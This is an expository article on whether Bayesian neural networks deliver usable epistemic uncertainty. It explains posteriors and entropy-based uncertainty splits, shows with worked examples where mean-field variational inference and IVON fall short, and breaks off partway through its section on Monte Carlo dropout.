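# Whether Bayesian deep learning delivers usable epistemic uncertainty

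## Bayesian neural networks and the uncertainty they promise

Bayesian deep learning applies Bayesian statistics to neural networks. After training, an ordinary network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over those values. Many settings of the weights may fit the training data about equally well, and the network averages the predictions from all settings, giving more influence to the more probable ones. The more these predictions disagree about an input, the less the training data have narrowed down the answer, so the amount of disagreement is a candidate measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.

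A measure of uncertainty matters most where errors have serious consequences. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the example of a model that is 95% confident in the wrong class. Nobody has a reason to check its answer, but if the model reported high uncertainty, a person could step in before anyone acted on it.

The approach dates from the early 1990s. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) used it to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs and to compare models. *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (Neal, 1994) sampled weights by simulation and obtained good results with large networks on small data sets, where one would ordinarily expect a large network to memorise the data and predict badly.

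### From a prior to a model average

A neural network is a function $f(x, w)$ of an input $x$ and a list of weights $w$. In a classifier, the output is a set of probabilities, one for each class. In regression, where the outcome is a number, the output is a predicted value, often with a variance. Ordinary training adjusts $w$ step by step to reduce the error on a data set $D$ of inputs $x_i$ with known outcomes $y_i$, and ends with a single set of weights.

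The Bayesian treatment starts before the data, with a prior $p(w)$: a distribution over weights that expresses which settings are plausible in advance. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance, $1/\lambda$, for every weight. The data enter through the likelihood, the probability that a given setting of the weights assigns to the observed outcomes:

$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

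The product treats the examples as independent of one another once the weights are known. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The denominator, known as the evidence, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Ordinary training is closely related to this formula. With the Gaussian prior, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

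$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The sum is the standard training loss, and the last term penalises large weights. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this prior corresponds to weight decay, which is routinely used in training. The $w$ that minimises the whole expression is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the setting with the highest posterior density. Ordinary regularised training finds approximately this solution.

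What separates the Bayesian method from ordinary training is therefore the next step. Instead of predicting with the MAP solution alone, it predicts with the model average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Suppose that only two settings of the weights exist and that the prior gives them equal probability. Setting A assigns the observed data a probability of 0.02, and setting B assigns it 0.01. The posterior is then 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If A gives a new image a 0.9 chance of showing a tumour and B gives it 0.3, the model average is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. The MAP solution, A, would have given 0.9. MacKay's companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), called this effect "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs and found that it improved performance.

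A real network has millions or billions of weights, and the integrals have one dimension for each. A grid with ten values for each of just 100 weights would have $10^{100}$ points. The integrals also have no closed-form solution, because the output depends on the weights nonlinearly and the posterior has many separate peaks. (Some of these peaks are equivalent, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged.) *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) identifies the evidence integral as a particular obstacle to standard methods. Given a sample of weights $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior, one could estimate the average by taking the mean of the $S$ predictions, but drawing that sample is hard. Practitioners therefore use approximations such as variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation or, with far more computation,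 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

### Separating ignorance from noise

A predicted probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Someone about to toss a coin known to be fair should give heads a probability of 0.5, and so should someone about to toss a bent coin for the first time without knowing which way it leans. A hundred practice tosses would change the prediction for the bent coin but not for the fair one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome and remains even if the right weights are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and relevant data can reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variability may count as either kind, depending on the model class and the input features. A coin toss is noise for a model given only the coin, but much less so for one also given a high-speed film of the throw.

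For classifiers, the usual way to separate the two relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The epistemic part is the entropy of the model average minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

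$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_w\, p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\, H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;=\; \text{epistemic},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the posterior. Information theorists know this difference as the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives it a plain reading: it is how much uncertainty about the outcome would disappear, on average, if one learned the weights.

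Suppose a problem has two classes and two equally probable settings of the weights. One setting predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a total entropy of 0.693 nats. Each prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of only 0.325, so the epistemic part is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both settings instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and the total entropy are the same as before, but each prediction also has an entropy of 0.693, so the epistemic part is 0. A user who saw only the model average could not tell these cases apart, although more data might settle the disagreement in the first case and would not help in the second, where the settings already agree that the classes are equally likely.

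Regression has an analogous split that uses variance. The aleatoric part is the average of the variances that the individual settings predict, and the epistemic part is the variance of their predicted means. The split by entropy is disputed. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) replaces it with a variance measure, partly because mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) replies that such objections are actually about the choice of loss function.

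### Four tests of usable uncertainty

Every quantity so far is computed from the model's own probabilities. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) warn that such quantities don't reliably show whether a model deserves trust, and that only a comparison with outside data can. Usable uncertainty must therefore be calibrated on familiar inputs, rise on unfamiliar ones, fall as relevant data is added, and improve decisions.

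A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error, a common summary, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. If a network is 90% confident about each of 1,000 images and gets 700 right, the gap in that bin is 0.2. Calibrated predictions can still be useless. A forecaster who gives the yearly frequency of rain as the chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Researchers therefore also report scores such as the negative log-likelihood, which reward sharp predictions as well as calibrated ones. Calibration is also a property of the model average as a whole. It can be checked by counting how often it rained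 after a forecast of 80%, but there is no such count for the epistemic part alone.

Inputs can be unfamiliar to different degrees. Under covariate shift, inputs occur with different frequencies than in training, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as when a crop-yield model trained on wet years is used in a drought. A novel, or out-of-distribution, input is one that is unlikely or impossible under the training distribution. A standard experiment trains a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tests it on images of house numbers. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift, so that behaviour has to be measured separately.

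Researchers usually measure how well an uncertainty score detects novel inputs with the AUROC, the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three novel inputs have epistemic uncertainties of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and two familiar ones have 0.25 and 0.1, the novel input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore does not show that the size of the uncertainty is meaningful.

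Statisticians have a model in which uncertainty visibly rises away from the data and falls near them. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x, x')$ sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Take a kernel that equals 1 when the inputs coincide and fades to 0 as they move apart. After one noise-free observation at $x_1$, the variance of the function at $x$ is

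$$1 - k(x, x_1)^2,$$

which is zero at the observation and close to 1 far away. Bayesian neural networks have a direct link to this model. In a technical report, Neal (1994) showed that a Gaussian prior on a network's output weights yields a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. The design of the network and the prior on its other weights then determine the kernel, which need not be one that fades with distance.

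The third test is that uncertainty falls with relevant data. A posterior normally narrows as data accumulate, but the epistemic part should also indicate how much further data would help, which is harder to achieve. Bickford Smith and colleagues checked this in very simple models that allow exact computation and are sure to recover the truth given unlimited data. After 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, they compared the epistemic part with the drop in entropy that infinite further data would bring. The match could be poor when observations were few, and it improved as they accumulated. Since the inference was exact, the error arose entirely because the model failed to predict its future data.

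The final test is how well a measure supports decisions, and a measure can do well here after doing badly on the previous test. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next. Choosing by total entropy selects inputs that are merely noisy, while choosing by the epistemic part selects inputs the model can still learn from. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the epistemic part led to better predictions in active learning even in set-ups where total entropy more accurately estimated the long-run drop in entropy. They attribute this to the epistemic part tracking what the next observation would reveal about the weights, which matters more in active learning than the long-run drop. Other decisions, such as when to hand a case to a human expert, may favour a different measure.

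### The four premises

The argument that a Bayesian neural network will pass these tests rests on four premises:

1. The computed distribution is close to the exact posterior.
2. The prior and the likelihood are reasonable.
3. The model class, meaning all the input-outcome relations that some setting of the weights can express, contains the true process.
4. Plausible weights disagree where the network is ignorant.

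Probability theory guarantees calibrated predictions under ideal conditions. If the true weights are drawn from the prior, the outcomes are drawn from the likelihood, and the posterior is computed exactly, then the model average is the correct probability of an outcome given everything observed. Over many repetitions, each with newly drawn weights and outcomes, events with a stated probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time, on novel inputs as well as familiar ones. But this guarantee is an average over all the problems the prior could generate. A practitioner has only one problem and has to hope that the prior describes it sensibly.

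Neal acknowledged the difficulty with premises 1 and 2 in the abstract of his 1994 thesis, where he wrote that integrating over the posterior is computationally very demanding and that the prior over weights "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". People have beliefs about functions, for example that a small change in a photograph should rarely change what it shows, but hardly any about individual weights. The likelihood can also be wrong. If it counts many near-duplicates of the same photograph as independent evidence, the posterior will be too narrow even when computed exactly.

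Premise 3 is hard for any model to satisfy, and when it fails, the posterior can concentrate more tightly around a wrong answer as data accumulate.

The classic argument for premise 4 is that the data leave a large network's weights badly underdetermined. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* cites experiments that found large valleys in the training loss, where the error stays very low but different weights give functions that make meaningfully different predictions on test data. Averaging their predictions can help most in that situation. But disagreement on test data from the same source as the training data does not show that the functions also disagree on novel inputs, where a user most needs a warning.

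A Bayesian model can have zero epistemic variance far from any data. Suppose a model with one weight predicts $w \sin x$, and the posterior for $w$ has variance $s^2$ after observations between $x = 0$ and $x = 3$. The epistemic variance at any input is then $s^2 \sin^2 x$. At $x = 100\pi$, or about 314, it is exactly zero because all values of $w$ give the same prediction there. This certainty is justified if the modeller has good grounds to believe that the true relation is a multiple of a sine wave. If the sine was only a convenient choice, the certainty is unjustified, and even an exact posterior would not reveal the mistake.

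## Variational inference

Variational inference turns the computation of a posterior into an optimisation problem. One chooses a family of simple distributions over the weights, then uses gradient descent, as in ordinary training, to search for the member closest to the exact posterior. This requires little enough computation to be practical for large networks. But if no member of the family resembles the posterior, a longer search will not help. Premise 1 therefore depends on the choice of family as well as on the search.

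### The evidence lower bound

Call the simple distribution $q(w)$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it is from the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)\big].$$

This divergence, called the reverse KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It averages over $q$, which is easy to sample, whereas the forward KL divergence averages over the posterior, which is hard to sample. The reverse divergence is large if $q$ gives probability to weights that have almost none under the posterior, but it barely penalises $q$ for missing regions where the posterior probability is high. A single Gaussian therefore tends to fit one peak of the posterior and miss the others.

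The formula still contains the posterior, and with it the unknown evidence $p(D)$. Substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid D)\big),$$

where $p$ alone stands for the prior. The left side does not depend on $q$. Raising the first part of the right side therefore lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount, and nobody has to compute the evidence. That first part is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO: since a divergence is never negative, it cannot exceed $\log p(D)$.

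The earlier example with two settings of the weights illustrates the identity. The prior was 1/2 for each setting, and the settings gave the data probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, so the evidence is 0.015 and its logarithm is −4.20. Choosing $q = (1/2, 1/2)$ gives an ELBO of −4.26, and the gap of 0.06 equals the divergence of $q$ from the posterior (2/3, 1/3). Putting all the probability on the better setting lowers the ELBO to −4.61, because the divergence from the prior increases by more than the expected log-likelihood does.

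Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, made the method practical for most network designs by estimating the average over $q$ from random samples of the weights. The version now in common use is Bayes by Backprop, from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). Each weight $w_j$ has a trainable mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and training repeats three steps:

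1. Draw a number $\varepsilon_j$ from a standard Gaussian for each weight and set $w_j = m_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$.
2. Run the network with these weights on a batch of data, and add the batch's share of the KL term to the prediction loss.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to every $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$, and adjust them to reduce the total.

Because all the randomness is in $\varepsilon_j$, the gradient passes through the sampled weight to its mean and standard deviation. With a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term for one weight is

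$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(m_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The $m_j^2$ part is ordinary weight decay, and the logarithm keeps $\sigma_j$ from shrinking to zero.

Early results were encouraging but gave little evidence about uncertainty. On a speech-recognition benchmark, Graves reduced the error rate from 27.1% with maximum-likelihood training to 23.8%, and remarked that predicting with the single most probable setting under $q$ seemed to work well. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* reported accuracy comparable to dropout on handwritten digits and more reasonable predictions away from the data in a simple regression.

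Both methods use what is known as a mean-field family, in which every weight is independent of all the others:

$$q(w) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j;\, m_j, \sigma_j^2).$$

A diagonal Gaussian only doubles the number of trained parameters. A Gaussian with a covariance for every pair of weights would need about 500 billion covariances for a network with a million weights. But MacKay warned in 1992 that weights are too strongly correlated in the posterior for a diagonal approximation to work. A regression with two weights is enough to show the problem.

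### A regression with two weights

Let $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \text{noise}$, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1. The training set has ten inputs, each either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Every observation therefore measures the sum $w_1 + w_2$ or its negative, and none carries information about the difference $w_1 - w_2$. The function's value is the sum at the familiar input (1, 1) and the difference at the novel input (1, −1).

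The exact posterior is a Gaussian. Its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, starts with 1 on the diagonal from the prior, and each observation adds 1 to all four entries:

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \Lambda^{-1} = \frac{1}{21}\begin{pmatrix} 11 & -10 \\ -10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the function at $x$ is $x^\top \Sigma x$, which is 2/21 ≈ 0.095 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1). Before any data, it was 2 at both points. The observations have correctly reduced the uncertainty at (1, 1), where they are relevant, and left it unchanged at (1, −1).

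A mean-field distribution cannot reproduce this. If two weights are independent, their sum and their difference have the same variance, $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$. Minimising the reverse KL divergence sets each weight's variance to $1/\Lambda_{jj} = 1/11$, the variance that weight would have if the other were known. The resulting variance is 2/11 = 0.182 at both inputs, so it detects novelty no better than chance. It is almost twice the exact value at the familiar input and one eleventh of the exact value at the novel one.

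The fault would be hard to detect by testing on familiar data. A new outcome also contains noise with variance 1, so the approximation gives a total variance of 1.182 at (1, 1), where the correct value is 1.095, and its 95% interval contains about 96% of outcomes. At (1, −1) it still gives 1.182, but the correct value is 3, so its 95% interval contains only 78% of outcomes.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proved that the pattern is general in linear regression with equal prior variances and known noise. The mean-field mean is exact, so only the variance can be wrong. Averaged evenly over all directions of the input space, the variance is too small, which agrees with the method's long-standing reputation for overconfidence. But averaged over the training inputs, it is at least as large as the exact variance,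 and the same holds along the direction in which those inputs vary most. Across the principal directions of the posterior, the ratios of mean-field to exact variance average exactly 1, so an overestimate in one direction requires an underestimate in another. In the example, the ratios are 21/11 and 1/11.

This bears on the cold posterior effect, the finding that narrowing the posterior often improves a network's predictions. Raising a Gaussian posterior to the power $1/T$ multiplies its variances by $T$ and leaves its mean in place. If mean-field variances are too large on familiar data, a temperature below 1 will bring them closer to the exact values there, and a temperature above 1 can do the same where they are too small. No single temperature repairs both inputs in the example:

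| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.52 |
| (1, −1), novel | 2 | 0.182 | 11 |

The model in these theorems has the correct prior and likelihood, so cooling can help even when the approximation is the only error. Cooling may also help because of problems with the prior, the likelihood or data augmentation.

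The problem gets worse with more weights. Suppose the ten inputs keep their length but spread evenly over $P$ coordinates instead of two. The exact variance at a training input is still 2/21, but the mean-field variance is $2/(1 + 20/P)$. With 1,024 weights it is 1.96, compared with a prior variance of 2. The data have pinned down one direction in the space of weights, but the mean-field approximation divides that information among all the coordinates, so the variance of each weight hardly changes. Odgers and colleagues plotted a case of this kind with 1,024 weights and could barely distinguish the mean-field prediction from the prior. Predicting with the MAP solution, which ignores epistemic uncertainty, gave far better results on familiar data.

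They also tested less artificial problems. They fitted a linear model on 500 fixed nonlinear features to several standard regression data sets, which let them compute the exact posterior. On familiar test data, the mean-field prediction was closest to the exact one at a temperature below 1, by every measure of distance they tried. For data outside the training range, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1. Their evidence from neural networks is more limited. In one small experiment, a network with layers of 512 units had much wider intervals around the training data than one with 16 units, although both fitted the data reasonably well.

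### Uncertainty between clusters of data

In a neural network the weights multiply one another and pass through nonlinear functions, so the linear theorems do not carry over directly. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, a)$ for an input $a$. Take two points $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of the origin, and a point $r$ on the line between them that is closer to the origin than either. Under any mean-field Gaussian,

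$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of data on either side of the origin, it cannot exceed 0.14 in the gap between them, however wide the gap is. The bound applies to every member of the variational family, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove it.

The reason lies in how independent weights combine. Hold the first layer's weights fixed, and let $a_i(x)$ be the input to hidden unit $i$, $v_i$ its output weight and $b$ the output bias. The variance is then

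$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[v_i]\, \max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each term in the sum is flat and then curves upwards along any line, so the sum is convex and cannot have a hump between two low points. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, and these could create the hump. Uncertainty in the first layer adds another part, which is not convex but obeys a bound of a similar kind. (Foong and colleagues prove a convexity result for Monte Carlo dropout too, which one can read as variational inference with a different family.)

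This restriction would be harmless if the exact posterior shared it, as the exact posterior of a linear regression does. To test whether it does for neural networks, Foong and colleagues trained a mean-field network with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points. They compared it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but nearly exact sampling method, and with the Gaussian process that the network approaches at infinite width. The two references agreed closely, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them, but the mean-field network's uncertainty was no higher in the gap than at the data.

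The theorem fails for deeper networks. With two hidden layers and enough units, a mean-field distribution can approximate any continuous mean function together with any continuous variance function. The proof uses one unit in the second layer for the mean and another for the variance. In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) extended the result from means and variances to whole predictive distributions. They argued that a deep network may not need correlated weights, since only the functions matter.

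Farquhar and colleagues' argument is easiest to follow in a network without nonlinearities, whose layers multiply into a single matrix. Two entries of that matrix might be $ab$ and $ac$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent weights. The entries are correlated because both contain $a$. They proved that with three layers of independent weights, every pair of entries can be correlated. They also sampled from the posterior of networks with about 1,000 weights on a toy classification task. They fitted two Gaussians to samples from a single peak, one with all covariances and one with none. Dropping the covariances made the fit much worse in shallow networks, but the difference nearly disappeared as depth increased.

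Training may not find these good solutions. Farquhar and colleagues themselves noted that a mean-field distribution matching the exact predictions may need an enormously wide network and very small weight variances, either of which could give it a very low ELBO. Foong and colleagues tested the point by comparing predictions instead of weights. In networks with up to ten hidden layers, mean-field inference often underestimated the standard deviation between the two clusters by a factor of ten, and depth did not help. They then started training from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap. Optimising the ELBO removed that uncertainty, which means a worse approximation scored higher than a good one in the same family.

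Uncertainty estimates from mean-field networks can lead to worse decisions than having no uncertainty estimates at all. In an active-learning experiment on naval propulsion data, Foong and colleagues began with five labelled points and added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest predictive variance. With the infinite-width Gaussian process, this strategy reduced the test error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for points chosen at random. With a one-layer mean-field network, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, about as bad as always predicting the average outcome, because it never selected points from the clusters nearest the centre. With four layers, the two strategies performed about equally, with errors of 0.31 and 0.32.

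The case for depth therefore rests mainly on large image classifiers, where exact inference is unavailable, so only performance can be compared. Farquhar and colleagues collected published ImageNet results in which diagonal and structured approximations reached similar accuracy. They judged the remaining differences marginal, but for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights visited late in training, the diagonal version had about twice the calibration error of the version with correlations (0.046 against 0.020 on one network, and 0.057 against 0.028 on another).

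### Wide networks that ignore the data

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) shows that as hidden layers get wider, the best mean-field approximation approaches the prior, as if there had been no data. The result holds at any depth, given a fixed data set, Gaussian noise and an odd activation function, meaning one for which $\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$, such as tanh. Under the same conditions, the exact posterior approaches the posterior of a Gaussian process, which fits the data.

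The proof starts from the fact that the prior is itself a member of the mean-field family, with a KL term of zero. The optimal $q$ must have an ELBO at least as high. Since the likelihood can improve only so much, the KL term of the optimal $q$ stays below a constant that does not depend on the width. That constant acts as a budget for moving weights away from the prior. With an odd activation, the hidden units average to zero under the prior, so a non-zero mean prediction requires $q$ to shift the weights on both sides of the hidden layer. For one hidden layer and inputs with $D$ components, this gives

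$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{M}}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{D}}\right)\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

With a fixed budget, the right side shrinks to zero as $M$ grows. A similar bound pulls the variance back to its prior value.

The bounds are too loose to predict behavior at ordinary widths, and they get looser with depth. But in a small experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the mean prediction of a one-layer network was already within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width passed 1,000. The theorem does not extend to ReLUs. Coker and colleagues constructed a data set that a very wide ReLU network still fits sensibly, but on the other data sets they tried, wider ReLU networks also tended to fit worse.

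A natural remedy is to give the data more weight. Many practitioners multiply the KL term by a temperature below 1, which amounts to raising the likelihood alone to the power $1/T$. (A cold posterior raises the prior to that power as well.) Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out how fast the temperature must fall with width in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. They considered schedules of the form $T = \tau / M^c$:

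- At $c = 1/2$, a suitable $\tau$ recovers the exact posterior mean, but the variance remains that of the prior.
- At $c = 1$, a suitable $\tau$ recovers the exact variance, but by then the mean equals the plain least-squares fit, as if there were no prior.

In the linear regression of Odgers and colleagues, cooling could repair the variance on familiar data because the mean was already right. With a second layer, the approximation no longer recovers the mean either, and a schedule with one temperature cannot restore both because they respond to it at different rates. An alternative is to measure the divergence between distributions over functions instead of weights, but Zhang and Randrianarisoa note that this divergence can be infinite when the prior is specified directly on functions.

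### IVON and training at scale

Results like these had led many researchers to doubt that variational inference could work in large networks at all. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, answered with an optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). It trains a mean-field Gaussian at nearly the same cost as Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks. At each step IVON samples a set of weights $w$, computes the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss there, and estimates for each weight how sharply the loss curves:

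$$\hat h = \hat g \cdot \frac{w - m}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the gradient tends to grow as a weight moves away from its mean, the loss is steep in that direction. A running average $h$ of these estimates sets the size of the step for the mean $m$, and also the standard deviation,

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda (h + \delta)}},$$

where $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. Weights that the data constrain tightly get a small variance and the rest a larger one. In the two-weight regression this formula gives a variance of 1/11 again, so IVON solves the optimisation problem efficiently but keeps the limits of the family.

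The method trains large networks well. Shen and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 language models from scratch, and the models predicted text slightly better than those trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The largest, with 773 million weights, reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW. On ImageNet, a network with 26 million weights reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for AdamW and 76.6% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Its expected calibration error was 0.022, compared with 0.066 for AdamW and 0.038 for SGD. Using only the mean weights raised the error to 0.035, so most of the advantage over SGD came from averaging predictions over 64 samples. This is good evidence that the learned distribution improves calibration on familiar inputs.

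The gains on novel inputs were smaller. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with IVON distinguished house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.867 for SGD, which learns no distribution over weights. For photographs of flowers, the values were 0.890 and 0.863. Shen and colleagues illustrated the separation with the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so the experiment does not show that disagreement among the weights caused the separation. They also showed a toy regression in which IVON's predictions were suitably uncertain between clusters of data.

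A NeurIPS 2021 competition bears directly on premise 1. It scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which had taken hundreds of specialised processors to compute. An earlier version of IVON won both tracks, but the winning entry combined several separately trained Gaussians in a mixture, which is not a mean-field distribution and can cover several peaks of the posterior.

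These results don't contradict the theorem about wide networks, which assumes an odd activation function and a fixed data set as the width grows. The ImageNet network uses ReLUs, which are not odd, and had about 1.2 million training images. Calibration on familiar inputs is also a weak test of the variance, as the two-weight example showed.

Later work has mostly used IVON as an optimiser. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) added a correction that lowered the perplexity of a 125-million-weight GPT-2, but the extra computation cancelled any gain in speed, and tripling the batch size did about as well. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) adapted IVON to train under differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one training example. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) used IVON's random weights to make a language model try more varied answers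 during reinforcement learning, and *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applied IVON to small add-on modules for language models.

Reliability is less settled. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds, even with settings chosen by an exhaustive search. On one seed for which it reports scores on inputs beyond the training range, IVON did better than DMA, with a negative log-likelihood of −0.40 against 0.54.

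Other researchers have changed the variational family instead of the optimiser. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$ of two thin matrices and apply a mean-field distribution to the entries of $A$ and $B$. Weights that share a factor are then correlated, as $ab$ and $ac$ are, and the model has fewer trained parameters than ordinary mean-field inference. It detected novel inputs substantially better than the mean-field baseline and was often better calibrated. This fits the diagnosis that assuming independent weights harms mean-field inference, but the factorisation also restricts which functions the network can express, which may account for part of the improvement.

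## Monte Carlo dropout

Variational methods such as Bayes by Backprop and IVON need their own training procedure. Monte Carlo dropout instead gets its distribution over weights from networks already trained with dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, dropout switches off each unit in a layer with probability $p$, the dropout rate, so the network cannot depend on any one unit. Most implementations divide the outputs of the remaining units by $1-p$ to keep the average signal the same. At prediction time, standard dropout keeps all units on and produces a single answer.

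Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time as well. The same input goes through the network $T$ times, each time with a new random set of dropped units. The mean $\bar f$ of the $T$ predictions $f_t$ serves as the model average, and their spread serves as the epistemic uncertainty. In regression, the total variance also includes the noise variance, $1/\tau$:

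$$\mathrm{Var}[y] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (f_t - \bar f)^2 + \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) tests the method on a network trained on handwritten digits, using twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. Across 100 passes with dropout on, the class probabilities for the middle images varied widely, which would give a user reason to distrust the answer 5.

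### The variational argument

Dropping a unit is equivalent to setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Let $m_k$ be the vector of weights leaving unit $k$ when it is kept, including any rescaling. Dropout then defines a distribution $q$ over weights in which each unit $k$, independently of the others, has outgoing weights $m_k$ with probability $1-p$ and all zeros with probability $p$. Gal and Ghahramani treat this $q$ as a variational family whose trainable parameters are the $m_k$. Unlike a mean-field family, it makes the weights leaving a unit correlated, because they all become zero together.

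The next step is to work out the evidence lower bound for this family. Its first part is the expected log-likelihood under $q$. Drawing one random set of dropped units for each training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and that estimate is the ordinary dropout training loss with the sign reversed. The second part is the KL divergence from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, Gal and Ghahramani approximate it as

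$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{1-p}{2} \sum_k \lVert m_k \rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

which is weight decay. Ordinary training with dropout and weight decay therefore maximises the lower bound, apart from the constant. On this reading, anyone who had trained a network in this way already had an approximate posterior and was discarding it at prediction time. (Gal and Ghahramani derived the result for a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes, and noted that it also applies to Bayesian neural networks.)

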